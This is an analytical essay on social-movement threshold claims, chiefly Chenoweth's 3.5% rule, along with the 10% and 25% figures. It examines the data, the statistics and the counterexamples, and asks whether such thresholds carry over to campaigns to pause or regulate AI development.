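# Critical-Mass Thresholds for Social Movements and Whether They Apply to AI Campaigns

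## What a threshold claim says and how to check one

A critical-mass threshold is a share of a population above which, its proponents claim, social change happens and below which it fails. The term "critical mass" comes from nuclear physics, where it means the smallest amount of fissile material that can sustain a chain reaction. Social scientists use it for situations where what one person does depends on how many others are already doing it. They also speak of a tipping point, where a small increase in a minority's size produces a large change in what everyone does.

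Researchers have not agreed on where the threshold lies. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) mentions theorists who simulated the spread of words and got 10% of the population, and observers of women in corporate leadership who guessed 30%. Related work on gender conventions went as high as 40%.

Campaigners mostly cite three figures: 3.5% of a country in the streets, 10% firmly committed, or 25% of a group. Such figures now appear in campaigns about artificial intelligence. Stop AI, an American civil-resistance group, wants governments to permanently ban the development of AI that is generally more intelligent than any one human. Its published plan is to bring 3.5% of the US population into peaceful protest, and it says, "If we get that 3.5% population threshold we can stop AI development." Whether this claim is true, and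 what exactly it means, matters for how a group uses its resources. A group that accepts the claim has good reason to put nearly everything into turnout, while one that doubts it might spend the same money on lobbying or on fewer, better-trained organisers.

### The three numbers

In *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, the Harvard political scientist Erica Chenoweth (2024) describes the rule as the claim that no government has withstood a challenge by 3.5% of its population during a peak event. The claim rests on the Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes (NAVCO) data, which catalogue campaigns to remove a government, expel an occupier or secede. The 10% figure comes from a mathematical model in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011). The 25% figure comes from an experiment in which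 Centola's team paid strangers online to agree on a name for a face, then planted people in each group who pushed a different name.

| Figure | People counted | Out of what population | Predicted outcome | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | People observed at a campaign's largest single event | The population of the country | The government falls, the occupier leaves or the territory secedes | Historical data on past campaigns |
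| 10% | Simulated agents who never change their opinion and keep pressing it on others | All agents in the simulation | Everyone else adopts the minority's opinion, and fast | Mathematical model |
| 25% | Planted participants who stick to a new name | All members of an online group of 20 to 30, planted ones included | Most of the others switch to the new name | Laboratory-style experiment |

The three figures in the left-hand column measure different things, so 3.5% is not a more optimistic estimate of the same quantity. In a country of 340 million, roughly the size of the United States, they would come to 12 million, 34 million and 85 million people. The 12 million are people in the street on one particular day. The 34 million and the 85 million would have to hold to their position for as long as it took, whatever their neighbours did, and the research behind those two figures did not observe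 any country.

People also tend to change the population in the third column when they reuse a figure. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben applies 3.5% to the world's 8 billion people and gets a movement of 280 million. His arithmetic is correct, but the denominator is different. Each of Chenoweth's cases involved a population opposing whoever ruled it, and the world has no single government for 280 million people to confront.

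### Attending, supporting and being committed

Attendance counts the people present at an event and doesn't measure their commitment. A football crowd can include people who came because a friend had a spare ticket and leave out devoted fans who are at work. The usual measure for protest is peak participation, which is the number of people observed at a campaign's largest single event divided by the national population. The Commons Library, an online collection of resources for campaigners, stresses that the 3.5% figure uses that single event and not the total over a campaign. A total would count someone who went to five marches five times.

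Public support is the share of people who tell a pollster that they favour a policy, whether or not they act on it. Nearly every household on a street might sincerely say that the park needs a clean-up, since saying so takes no effort, but only six people might turn up to help.

Commitment is different from support. In the models and experiments, a committed minority consists of people who hold to one position whatever others do. Suppose a group of friends chats on one messaging app and two of them would rather use another. One stays on the old app because the conversation is there. The other has deleted it and will answer only on the new one, which inconveniences the rest of the group. Both support a change, but only the second is committed.

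Attendance and support tend to go together, but there is no fixed ratio between them. Chenoweth, quoted by the Commons Library, calls large-scale participation "the tip of the iceberg" because much broader support usually lies underneath, but adds that nobody can work out how much support a movement needs without comprehensive polling. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites a YouGov survey in which just under half of Americans approved, at least somewhat, of the No Kings protests against the Trump administration, a far larger share than took part.

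Stop AI's plan shows how easily support can be mistaken for participation. It cites a 2023 poll in which 63% of Americans said regulators should actively try to prevent AI superintelligence, and takes such polls as a sign that getting 3.5% of the population into the streets is achievable. That would require about one in eighteen of those supporters to turn out on the same day, and the poll did not measure whether they would. *Theory of Change*, by the campaign group PauseAI, starts from similar polling but concludes that a lack of public support cannot be why no pause exists, since most people already want AI slowed down.

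Commitment is the hardest of these to measure with a survey. In the model of Xie and colleagues, committed agents are immune to influence and never stop arguing their side. Someone who favours AI regulation today but may lose interest by spring isn't committed in this sense, so a poll showing 10% support is little evidence that a campaign has the 10% in the model. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes follow the sociologist Charles Tilly in treating numbers and commitment as separate signals to politicians, alongside unity and worthiness. They also write of "reaching critical mass in two to three years" but don't give a number for critical mass, so readers can't test the claim.

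### Four readings of a threshold

"You need 3.5%" can mean at least four things.

The 3.5% rule can mean that every campaign that gets 3.5% of the population to take part wins, which is how Stop AI reads it. A single failure above 3.5% would refute this claim, and Chenoweth reports one. Bahrain's movement of 2011 to 2014 involved over 6% of the population at its peak and was decisively defeated. Chenoweth now calls the rule "a tendency, rather than a law".

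It can mean that 3.5% is necessary, so that no campaign wins without it. A single success below 3.5% would disprove this, and according to Chenoweth, most of the nonviolent mass movements that succeeded never reached that share. The confusion is still common. A page from the Harvard Kennedy School, where Chenoweth teaches, describes the rule as the observation that most successful movements tended to mobilise at least 3.5%, which is close to the opposite of what Chenoweth found.

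A third reading is that the chance of success rises steeply around the threshold, while adding people further below or above it makes little difference. In the extreme case, the chance jumps from zero to one, so the threshold is both necessary and sufficient. Theorists of social conventions usually mean something like this. *Tipping to Climate Action* (2025) summarizes their models as ones in which the old convention persists until a committed minority exceeds a critical size, and then gives way.

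If outcomes jump at a threshold, cases just below it should end very differently from cases just above it. One pair of groups in the naming experiment fit this prediction. Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution* describes a group of 20 in which four planted dissenters achieved nothing and another group of 20 in which five converted everybody. The same prediction seems implausible when applied literally to history. The magazine Convergence points out that NAVCO lists the First Intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 1987, as a failure with 3.45% of the population taking part in 1990. If reaching 3.5% were enough to guarantee success, the uprising would have succeeded with 152,000 participants instead of 150,000.

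The weakest reading is a correlation in which larger campaigns win more often and no particular size is special. Part of that correlation may be a dose-response relation, in which more participation gradually brings more effect. Some or all of it may also come from something else. A government that nearly everyone despises will face large crowds, but its soldiers may also be ready to desert, in which case a much smaller crowd would have brought it down. Convergence makes roughly this argument, treating high turnout as a by-product of good organising at the right moment.

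An invented example shows how these readings differ. Suppose we sort a hundred past campaigns into four bands by turnout. If the win rates from the lowest band to the highest are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, success rises with size and there is no threshold, although someone who looked only at the top band could easily claim one. If the rates are 20%, 20%, 80% and 80%, success jumps between the second band and the third, but even that would not show that turnout caused the wins.

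The difference affects how a campaign should plan. If there is a real jump at the threshold, the last few thousand recruits needed to reach it matter more than all the earlier ones, and a campaign that expects to stall at half that number should perhaps not start. If the relation is dose-response, each recruit adds something, and stopping halfway still produces roughly half the effect. If organisation drives both turnout and victory, bussing people in to reach a target helps very little.

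### Five checks

Anyone who meets a threshold claim, old or new, can put these questions to it.

1. What did the researchers count? The answer should give the people, the population they come from and the period. "3.5% of Americans are with us" fails at once, because "with us" could mean marching, signing or nodding at a pollster.

2. What outcome does the number predict? In the NAVCO work, success meant that a campaign fully achieved its goal within a year of its peak, and that its own activities had a discernible effect on the result. In the 10% model the outcome is subtler than the slogan. The committed minority always wins in the end if the population is finite. What changes at about 10% is the wait, which below that point grows exponentially with the size of the population. None of the three predicts that a legislature will pass a bill.

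3. What would cause a jump? For social conventions there is a good answer. Ye and Zino (2024), in *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms*, give the example of a crowded pavement, where it hardly matters whether people keep left or right provided that others do the same. Once enough people have changed sides, the rest gain by following, and each one who follows strengthens the case for the next. Change of this kind can be very quick after a long wait: footbinding in rural China survived for centuries, including official attempts to abolish it from 1665, and then disappeared within about thirty years. For 3.5% the proposed causes are different. The Commons Library lists disruption that becomes costly for elites, a visible display of wider sympathy, and defection, which is the withdrawal of cooperation by people a ruler depends on, such as soldiers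 and officials. Where the cause is missing, there is no reason to expect the number.

4. How strong is the evidence? Historical data come from real governments facing real crowds, but nobody can rerun a revolution with half the turnout to see what happens. A model gives an exact answer for people who behave as its equations assume. An experiment can vary the size of the minority and hold the rest steady, which makes it the best of these at showing cause, and Centola's team did so with 194 people in ten groups who were naming pictures for money. One further doubt applies to 3.5% in particular. The campaigns in the data took place before anyone had heard of the rule, and Chenoweth says that no one knows whether it will hold once people set out to reach it.

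5. Does the new case resemble the old ones? Both teams behind the empirical figures urge caution here. Chenoweth warns that the findings may not carry over to reform movements with other kinds of goals, and Centola and colleagues write that they do not expect 25% to be a universal value. Centola was less guarded with Scientific American, and offered the tipping point as encouragement to Black Lives Matter and #MeToo. To judge resemblance, it helps to ask who has the power to grant the demand, and whether that person or body depends on the people who are protesting.

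AI campaigns make different demands. Some want laws that would make developers disclose how they test their systems. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, the organisers' page for a London march on 5 December 2026, called for democratic oversight and regulation. Others want an AI pause, which would halt the development of more capable systems for a time or until conditions are met. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called on Americans to walk out on 20 October 2026 with the demand "Freeze AI Now". PauseAI wants a global halt backed by a binding international treaty.

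## How the 3.5% figure was calculated

### From 5% to 3.5%

The 3.5% figure revises an older figure of 5%. In *The Rebel's Dilemma* (1995), the political scientist Mark Lichbach argued that a government could not survive if 5% of its population mobilised against it. Lichbach also thought that no opposition could hope to get past 5%, because of free riding. If a dictator falls, everyone who disliked the dictator benefits, including those who stayed at home, but only those who marched risked their jobs or their lives. Most people therefore do best by letting others march. The idea got its name from Lichbach's article *The 5% Rule*, published the same year.

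Chenoweth checked the claim against the NAVCO data and announced the result in a talk in Boulder, Colorado. Chenoweth lowered the threshold to 3.5% in the written text, which a Spanish-language site reposted as *Conferencia de Erica Chenoweth el 21 de septiembre de 2013*. No campaign in the data had failed above that level. For the United States at the time, this reduced the target from about 16 million people to about 11 million.

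The figure does not appear in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, which Chenoweth and Maria Stephan had published from the same data two years earlier. Chenoweth did the analysis after the book, according to a 2019 Harvard Gazette interview, *Nonviolent resistance proves potent weapon*. The book's main finding is that nonviolent campaigns won about twice as often as violent ones, and Chenoweth and Stephan tested whether this held after controlling for the regime's type, power and use of repression. The 3.5% figure describes the largest campaigns without any such adjustment.

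### What went into the data

In 2006 Chenoweth, then a doctoral student, thought violence was the logical way to fight a dictatorship, and Stephan suggested testing that idea. They collected the data for that test, not to find a threshold. The data cover 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, more than a hundred of them nonviolent. "The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns," the first chapter of their book, gives the rules for including a campaign.

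They define a campaign as a series of visible, continuing actions towards a political goal. It may last days or years, and it has recognisable leaders and often a name, which distinguishes it from a spontaneous riot. It also works outside normal political channels, through actions such as strikes, boycotts and sit-ins rather than voting, lobbying or interest-group organising. In the talk, Chenoweth also sets a minimum of 1,000 observed participants.

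Chenoweth and Stephan restricted the data to maximalist campaigns partly because scholars usually associate such aims with armed struggle, which makes them a hard case for nonviolence. *The rule of 3.5% has been broken* (Tanner, 2021), a blog post for the animal-rights group Direct Action Everywhere, gives the more practical reason that the success of such campaigns is easier to judge. It is clear whether a dictator has left power, but harder to say whether a movement has won if it asked for a ban on factory farming and got larger cages.

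For nonviolent campaigns, Chenoweth and Stephan searched the scholarly literature, checked the results against encyclopedias and case studies, and then asked experts whether they had missed any, especially failed ones. For violent campaigns, they relied mainly on existing databases of wars and insurgencies, one of which includes only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths. They acknowledge that both sets omit campaigns that were suppressed early. This probably matters little for the largest campaigns, because a movement that has brought one in thirty people onto the streets is hard to overlook, although Chenoweth later identified a failed campaign of that size in Brunei in 1962. It matters more for the comparison with smaller campaigns, whose success rate will look too high if many small failures are missing.

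A campaign counts as a full success only if it achieves its full goal within a year of its peak and through its own efforts. There is also a middle category, partial success. The Nazis left Greece because the Allies were winning the war, so the Greek resistance does not count as a full success. Convergence puts the First Intifada's peak in 1990 and its end in the Oslo Accords of 1993, so the one-year limit rules it out even for someone who regards the accords as a victory.

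### Counting the crowd

Peak participation is a fraction, and both its numerator and denominator involve choices. According to the Commons Library, the numerator was usually the size of the largest demonstration for a nonviolent campaign and the maximum number of fighters for an armed one. This method counts people who did nothing for a nonviolent campaign except attend a demonstration, but not the villagers who fed and hid guerrillas. That difference may partly explain why, as Chenoweth reports, every campaign above 3.5% was nonviolent.

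In the Philippines in 1986, President Ferdinand Marcos claimed victory in an election that monitors said he had lost, and the opposition candidate, Cory Aquino, led a rally of 2 million people. That was 3.6% of the country's population of about 56 million. A crowd of 1.9 million would have been 3.4%, below the 3.5% threshold, and nobody can count a crowd of that size to within 5%.

The population used as the denominator can matter even more. Convergence gives the First Intifada 150,000 participants and a share of 3.45%, which implies a population of about 4.3 million. The West Bank and Gaza had only about 2 million inhabitants at the time. Using that population raises the share to about 7.5%, which would mean the uprising failed despite reaching about twice the threshold.

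Adding up participants over a longer period would also give a very different number. Tanner cites estimates that 15 to 26 million Americans joined the Black Lives Matter protests at some point in the summer of 2020. That is roughly 5% to 8% of the population, but the share on any one day was much smaller.

The measure does not include duration, but Chenoweth's wording has caused some confusion about this. In the recorded version of the talk, *The success of nonviolent civil resistance*, Chenoweth speaks of "active and sustained participation", and in the 2019 interview imagines 11.5 million Americans keeping up mass noncooperation for nine to 18 months. Tanner, whose group had repeated the word "sustained" for years, admits to not knowing why Chenoweth used it.

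### The campaigns above the line

Very few campaigns passed 3.5%. In Convergence's ranking of the NAVCO campaigns, ten come above the First Intifada. Convergence doesn't say which release of the data it used, so the count may be off by a few.

Transcend Media Service's *The ‘3.5% Rule’* names three campaigns that reached the threshold: the People Power movement in the Philippines, Estonia's Singing Revolution of the late 1980s and Georgia's Rose Revolution of 2003. Chenoweth has also cited Czechoslovakia's Velvet Revolution of 1989, the fall of communism in Albania, Lebanon's Cedar Revolution of 2005 and some cases from after 2006, such as Sudan's 2019 uprising. The original ten were all nonviolent, and Chenoweth and Stephan found no nonviolent secession campaign that succeeded, so none of the ten can have been a successful bid for secession.

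In the published data for 1900 to 2006, 53% of nonviolent campaigns and 26% of violent ones succeeded. If we assume that 105 of the 323 campaigns were nonviolent and that all ten campaigns above 3.5% fully succeeded, we can subtract those ten from the totals to roughly estimate the success rate of campaigns below the threshold.

| Campaigns, 1900 to 2006 | Number | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
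| Above 3.5% (all nonviolent) | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Below 3.5%, nonviolent | about 95 | about 46 | about 48% |
| Below 3.5%, violent | about 218 | about 57 | about 26% |

On these figures, campaigns that never reached 3.5% accounted for nine in ten of all successes and about four in five nonviolent successes. Nonviolent campaigns that stayed below 3.5% still succeeded roughly half the time.

The gap between 48% and 100% is large, but if success rose steadily with size, any cutoff would also produce a gap. The 3.5% figure was also not far outside the normal range. Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy*, summarising Chenoweth's later findings, puts average participation at about 2% of the population in the 1980s and as much as 2.7% in the 1990s. An average movement of the 1990s would have needed about 30% more people to reach 3.5%.

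### What ten wins can show

Suppose that campaigns above 3.5% do sometimes fail, at a rate *f*. The chance that *n* of them all succeed is then (1 − *f*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *f* is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If *f* were higher than that, a record with no failures would be surprising.

With ten campaigns, 3/*n* is 30%, but the shortcut is a little rough for so few cases and the exact figure is 26%. So ten wins out of ten are compatible with a true failure rate of about one in four. Bringing the upper limit down to 5% would take around 60 campaigns without a failure, and bringing it down to 1% would take around 300, nearly as many as the whole collection contains.

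Even this is generous, because it treats the ten campaigns as independent. Czechoslovakia, Albania and Estonia all ended communist rule within a few years, as Soviet power was collapsing. Their governments may have fallen for a shared reason, in which case the three campaigns provide fewer than three independent pieces of evidence.

Luck is a poor explanation for the clean record if all ten campaigns fully succeeded. At the average success rate for nonviolent campaigns, 53%, ten full successes in a row would happen about once in 570 tries. But "no failures" may mean only that none of the ten was a total failure. Chenoweth and Stephan report that one in four nonviolent campaigns was a total failure, so a run like that would happen about 6% of the time even if size made no difference. The description published with the recorded talk fits this looser meaning, since it says that governments either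 accommodate the movement or, in extreme cases, disintegrate.

### A line just above the largest failure

Suppose a teacher sorts a class by height after an exam and finds that the tallest pupil who failed is 181 cm, so nobody of 182 cm or more failed. The teacher could find a line like this after any exam that the tallest pupil in the class passed, though the height would vary. There are no failures above the line because the teacher chose it to be above all of them, so it is no guide to how tall pupils will do next year.

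The largest failure in Convergence's ranking, the First Intifada, reached 3.45%, and 3.5% is the next round number. Whether or not Chenoweth chose 3.5% for that reason, a line drawn just above the largest failure will always have no failures above it. The line's position also depends on how researchers treat this one case. If they had called the First Intifada a partial success, the line could have dropped to just above the next failure on the list. If they had divided its participants by the population of the West Bank and Gaza, the line would have had to rise above 7.5%.

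The usual way to test a threshold chosen to fit past cases is to apply it to cases that weren't used to choose it. For 3.5%, those are campaigns since 2006, and Bahrain's failed with over 6% of the population participating. The same method applied today would have to put the threshold above 6%, where it would again have no exceptions. This objection doesn't affect the weaker claim that larger campaigns win more often, because that claim doesn't depend on a threshold.

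### Why size might bring down a government

One reason is disruption. The day after Marcos's inauguration, Filipinos held a general strike, boycotted the state media and his cronies' businesses, and withdrew their money from state-controlled banks. Chenoweth's example in the Harvard Gazette is South Africa, where black consumers kept working for white-owned businesses but stopped buying from them. After several months, the owners were demanding that the apartheid government act. This kind of pressure needs many participants, but they don't have to gather in one place. It depends on how many customers stay away and for how long, so the organisers made sure beforehand that the townships had enough food and other necessities.

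People also learn about their neighbours from the size of a crowd. In the talk, Chenoweth imagines living under a dictatorship, hearing about a demonstration at eight in the evening, and looking out of the window at half past eight. If there are six people in the square, it is better to stay in, but if there are 6,000, it might be safe to join. Each person who joins makes it safer for the next, so the crowd can keep growing. This is a tipping mechanism, but it explains how a protest grows, and in Chenoweth's story it takes effect at a few thousand people, far below 3.5% of most countries' populations.

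According to the Harvard Kennedy School, Chenoweth takes a large crowd as a sign of wide sympathy among everyone else, and officials can draw conclusions from the crowd too. If that sympathy is why large protests precede a government's fall, then 3.5% participation is a sign of the government's weakness rather than the cause of its fall, and the government would still be in trouble if rain had kept half the marchers at home.

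The third cause is defection. When hundreds of thousands of Serbs converged on Belgrade in October 2000 to make Slobodan Milošević leave office, police officers disobeyed orders to shoot. One explained, "I knew my kids would be in the crowd." In the Philippines, part of the army sided with the opposition, and civilians, including nuns and priests, surrounded the rebels' barracks to shield the rebels from troops still loyal to Marcos. Chenoweth argues more generally that a regime's supporters have friends and relatives, and a bigger crowd is more likely to include them.

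As a hypothetical example, suppose every police officer knows 100 people, drawn at random from the population. If 1% of the population is in the crowd, 63% of officers know someone there. At 2% it is 87%, and at 3.5% it is 97%. Real officers' friends are probably more loyal to the government than average, which would lower all three figures. But the share rises smoothly, and most of the gain comes early, so the mechanism is a good reason to expect size to matter but doesn't explain why there would be a threshold at 3.5%.

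### The limits Chenoweth sets

Chenoweth's cautionary paper on the rule first appeared in April 2020, according to the publication list on Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page, although Harvard's website gives the date as 2024. In it Chenoweth calls 3.5% a descriptive statistic and "not necessarily a prescriptive one". It summarises what happened in past cases, so a movement that reaches 3.5% won't necessarily succeed. Chenoweth thinks that momentum, organisation, strategic leadership and the ability to keep going are likely as important as numbers, and that movements often need them to reach 3.5%.

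In *XR*, an article for Peace News, Carlyle (2019) went through the list of campaigns in Chenoweth and Stephan's book and found that very few of those against a government had targeted a democracy. None had tried to unseat the government of a western industrial democracy. Carlyle still expects that two million people in Britain could achieve incredible things if they refused to cooperate for nine to 18 months, but that is a judgement about sustained noncooperation, and the NAVCO data contain no British case to support it.

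Finally, most of these campaigns weren't aiming at any percentage, and they took place before the internet, when drawing a crowd of that size required a great deal of other work. In the Philippines, one citizens' group had trained half a million volunteers to monitor the 1986 election before Aquino's 2 million supporters came out. Tanner points out that organisers can now use Facebook to fill a square with people who come once and go home, so the same headcount may reflect far less organisation. Chenoweth warns that organising only to hit a participation target "may create a loud but wildly unpopular minority". Tanner kept mass mobilisation as the group's strategy but advised its members against declaring so confidently that they will win if they reach 3.5%.

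## Whether the 3.5% pattern holds up

### Campaigns that failed above the line

On 14 February 2011, protesters frustrated with King Hamad and the ruling Al Khalifa family occupied the Pearl Roundabout in Bahrain's capital, Mabon recounts. Four weeks later, a Saudi-led force from the Gulf monarchies entered Bahrain by causeway, according to the human-rights group Salam DHR. The Al Khalifas stayed in power. Chenoweth puts peak participation at over 6% of the population, or at least 72,000 people in a country of about 1.2 million. Roughly half of those residents were foreign workers, so the share of citizens who took part was probably nearer 12%.

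*Friday on my mind* (Butcher and Pinckney, 2022) suggests why such a large crowd in Bahrain achieved so little. Most of the protesters came from the Shia majority, whom the Sunni-dominated government had long excluded, so the protests told the government little about whether its own supporters were wavering. The security forces were unlikely to defect for a similar reason. Serbian police held their fire because they expected their own children to be in the crowd, and a Sunni officer in Bahrain had much less reason to expect that.

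Brunei in 1962 is a weaker counterexample. The country had roughly 85,000 inhabitants, so about 3,000 people were enough to reach 3.5%, and the rebels were armed. British troops from Singapore defeated most of them within days. In summarizing the exceptions, Chenoweth mentions only one failed nonviolent movement, Bahrain's. In both countries, though, the ruler could call on soldiers from abroad, who had no ties to the local population.

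People often add Hong Kong and Belarus to the list. Peace Magazine counts both as failures, and a 2023 opinion column, The New World's *The “3.5% rule” needs protesting*, calls them "two spectacular counterexamples". For Hong Kong, the column uses the organisers' figure of 2 million for the march of 16 June 2019, more than a quarter of the population. The police estimated 338,000, which is still about 4.5%. But the marchers mainly wanted the government to withdraw an extradition bill, investigate the police and introduce universal suffrage, so it is doubtful whether this was a maximalist campaign. The government did withdraw the bill, contrary to the column's claim that the marchers achieved none of their aims.

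Protesters in Belarus clearly wanted Aleksandr Lukashenko to leave office after the disputed election of August 2020, but their turnout is uncertain. The New World puts the peak at 10% or more of the country's population without giving a source. Press estimates at the time for the largest march in Minsk ran from about 100,000 to a little over 200,000 people, which is between 1% and 2.5%.

| Campaign | Peak participation | Main aim | Outcome | Exception to the rule? |
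|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain, 2011–2014 | Over 6% | End or limit the monarchy's rule | Defeat | Yes |
| Brunei, 1962 | Above 3.5% | Overthrow the government by force | Defeat | Yes, but not a nonviolent one |
| Hong Kong, 2019 | 4.5% (police) to 27% (organisers) | Withdrawal of a bill, an inquiry, electoral reform | Government withdrew the bill and refused the rest | Only if the campaign counts as maximalist |
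| Belarus, 2020 | 1–2.5% (press) to 10% or more (The New World) | Remove the president | President stayed | Only if the high estimate is right |

It is just as uncertain whether some of the successful campaigns reached 3.5%. Chenoweth and Belgioioso's *The Physics of Dissent* puts participation in Sudan's 2019 uprising at around 1 million out of some 43 million people, or 2.3%, although Chenoweth has cited Sudan as a case above the threshold. The longer study behind that article, *The Physics of Dissent and the Effects of Movement Momentum*, notes that Chenoweth and Stephan recorded a million participants for the Philippines, which would be 1.8% of the population, not the 2 million that others quote. Learning how often campaigns above 3.5% fail would require listing all of them using one consistent method of counting. At the moment, two careful people could easily produce different lists.

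### Failures that may be missing from the data

The weaker claim, that larger campaigns win more often, depends on comparing large campaigns with small ones, and several political scientists think NAVCO is missing many failed campaigns.

Fabrice Lehoucq, in *Does Nonviolence Work?* (2015), identified 13 South American campaigns that seemed to meet NAVCO's criteria but were missing from the dataset. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those succeeded. Adding them would lower the success rate of nonviolent campaigns only slightly, from 53% to about 51%, but they come from a single continent. Alexei Anisin, in *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (2020), argues that NAVCO leaves out failed nonviolent revolutions and successful violent ones. Both omissions would make nonviolence look more effective than it is. According to the encyclopedia article *3.5% rule*, Anisin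 also objects that NAVCO overlooks the pivotal role of unarmed violence, such as throwing stones and burning cars, in some successful revolutions.

In a 2016 reply to Lehoucq, as summarised in *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak, 2023), Chenoweth accepted that the first version of the data had missed some cases but suggested that Lehoucq might have used different criteria. Chenoweth and colleagues have since enlarged the data. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) counts 628 campaigns between 1900 and 2019, of which 325 were nonviolent, about three times as many as in the original data. Of the campaigns that had ended, 51% of the nonviolent ones and 26% of the violent ones succeeded, almost the same rates as before. This is somewhat reassuring, but most of the later versions of NAVCO still start from published case studies and expert knowledge, so they may have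 the same gap.

### Dworschak's replication

Dworschak tested how much failed campaigns missing from the data would affect the main finding of *Why Civil Resistance Works*, that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan had supported that finding with eight regressions. Each predicts a campaign's success from whether it was nonviolent and a different set of other factors, such as regime type, government repression and population. Dworschak reran all eight with the original data and code.

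The coefficients came out the same. A positive coefficient means that nonviolent campaigns did better, and as a rule of thumb it should be at least about twice its standard error to count as statistically significant. In models 2, 3 and 8 it is well below that, yet the book marks all three with the stars for the highest level of significance.

| Model | Campaigns | Coefficient for nonviolence (standard error) | Significance level printed in the book | Significance level on replication |
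|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 141 | 0.91 (0.49) | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 153 | 0.52 (0.43) | 1% | Not significant |
| 3 | 163 | 0.43 (0.43) | 1% | Not significant |
| 4 | 323 | 1.09 (0.25) | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 323 | 1.26 (0.26) | 1% | 1% |
| 6 | 323 | 1.08 (0.28) | 1% | 1% |
| 7 | 134 | 0.96 (0.53) | 10% | 10% |
| 8 | 134 | 0.43 (0.68) | 1% | Not significant |

According to a footnote in the book, the stars in those three models mark the joint significance of nonviolence and the number of participants, even though they appear beside nonviolence alone. The three models with the strongest results, 4 to 6, don't include the number of participants. When a model does include it, nonviolence adds little or nothing clearly distinguishable from chance. This is roughly what we would expect from Chenoweth and Stephan's own theory that nonviolent campaigns win largely by attracting more people.

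Dworschak also argues that the data are missing failed nonviolent campaigns. The "streetlight" in the title comes from the joke about a drunk who searches for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Wars attract attention whether or not the rebels win, but the outside world may never hear of a nonviolent movement that fizzles out. The sources for the nonviolent campaigns make this gap worse. One was a study of transitions from autocracy to democracy, which are mostly successes by definition. Another covered only English-language works in British libraries.

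For the simulation, Dworschak used model 7, the most comprehensive model in which the effect of nonviolence was still significant. It covered 134 campaigns, of which 50 were nonviolent, and 29 of those succeeded. NAVCO contained another 28 failed nonviolent campaigns that the model had excluded because some of their data were missing. Dworschak filled in the missing data for each campaign in 50 plausible ways, which gave a pool of 1,400 realistic failures. He then added between one and five of these at random and reran the model, repeating this 10,000 times for each number added. On average, adding a single failure pushed the p-value for nonviolence above 0.1, the loosest limit that researchers normally accept.

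The loss of significance is a small change, because the p-value was about 0.07 to begin with. One more failure reduces the raw success rate of nonviolent campaigns in that sample from 58% to 57%, which is still about twice the 27% for violent campaigns. The simulation shows that the adjusted estimate was too imprecise to rely on heavily, but it doesn't show that the advantage of nonviolence disappears. When Dworschak took the number of participants out of the models, the result usually stayed significant with up to seven added failures in model 8 and up to 17 in model 7. However, an unmeasured factor as influential as the campaign's goals could then have accounted for the result. Dworschak concludes that the book's statistics are inconclusive, which is different from concluding that civil resistance doesn't work.

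None of this tests the 3.5% figure, because the comparison is between nonviolent and violent campaigns, not between large and small ones. The number of participants is a clearly significant predictor of success in both model 7 and model 8, so a campaigner can't use Dworschak's paper to show that size is irrelevant. In model 7, doubling the number of participants multiplies the odds of success by about 1.3, so a campaign that had an even chance with 1.75% of the population would have about a 57% chance with 3.5%. That is a gradual increase, but the model assumes a smooth curve and so could not have detected a jump.

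Adding the failed campaigns missing from the data, most of which were probably small, would weaken the case for nonviolence but strengthen the correlation between size and success.

### Whether the crowd causes the victory

During the Iranian revolution, the Shah showed some openness to reform, people concluded that protest might work, and the crowds grew until he fled in 1979. The crowds may have brought him down, but many people may also have joined because he already looked weak. If that happens often, successful movements will have larger crowds even where the extra people made no difference.

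Butcher and Pinckney looked for an instrumental variable, in this case something that makes protests larger but doesn't otherwise affect how a government responds. They chose Fridays in predominantly Muslim countries, because Friday prayers bring people together at the mosque, where they can see who else is willing to march. By looking only at the extra turnout that Fridays produce, they could exclude turnout that grew because people expected to win.

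Butcher and Pinckney first used a version of NAVCO that records individual protests, covering 14 predominantly Muslim countries between 1990 and 2012. Average turnout was about 16,000 on Fridays and 7,800 on other days. Elsewhere in the data, Friday protests were smaller than average. In a simple comparison, larger protests won more concessions, as expected, such as a promise of reform or the dismissal of a commander. When Butcher and Pinckney used only the variation in turnout explained by Fridays, the relation reversed. Going from about 100 protesters to about 12,000 lowered the chance of a concession by 9.5 percentage points. In a second dataset, covering 34 predominantly Muslim countries, the chance fell by 17 points between a medium-sized protest and a very large one.

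These numbers cannot be right for a typical protest. Governments made concessions on only about 3% of protest days in the first dataset and 14% in the second, and a 3% chance can't fall by 9.5 percentage points. It is also less certain that the effect is negative. The result loses statistical significance when the researchers exclude countries where Friday is part of the weekend, or when they allow a week for the concession instead of three days. Excluding those countries removes more than half the data, which may leave too little to detect the effect. Half the protests in the first dataset had around 100 people or fewer, far below 3.5% of a country's population.

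Still, the study is good evidence that the simple correlation exaggerates the effect of an extra protester. Butcher and Pinckney think that governments discount a Friday crowd because they expect it. They contrast Bahrain with Tunisia, where protests in the capital before President Ben Ali fell in January 2011 involved at most tens of thousands of people, under 1% of the population. But unions, women's groups, youth groups and religious parties all took part, which gave the government reason to doubt its support. The researchers advise movements to aim for turnout that the authorities do not anticipate. Authorities could fairly easily anticipate a march that organisers announce months ahead with a published target of 3.5%.

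### One big day or many

Peak participation leaves out what happens on the other days of a campaign. Chenoweth and Belgioioso tried to correct this with a measure they call momentum, after the formula in physics. They multiply the number of participants per thousand inhabitants by the number of protest events in the previous week. They checked whether momentum was high on the days between 1990 and 2014 when African leaders lost power irregularly, meaning outside the normal rules. Their main analysis covers 24 such departures among more than 290,000 daily observations.

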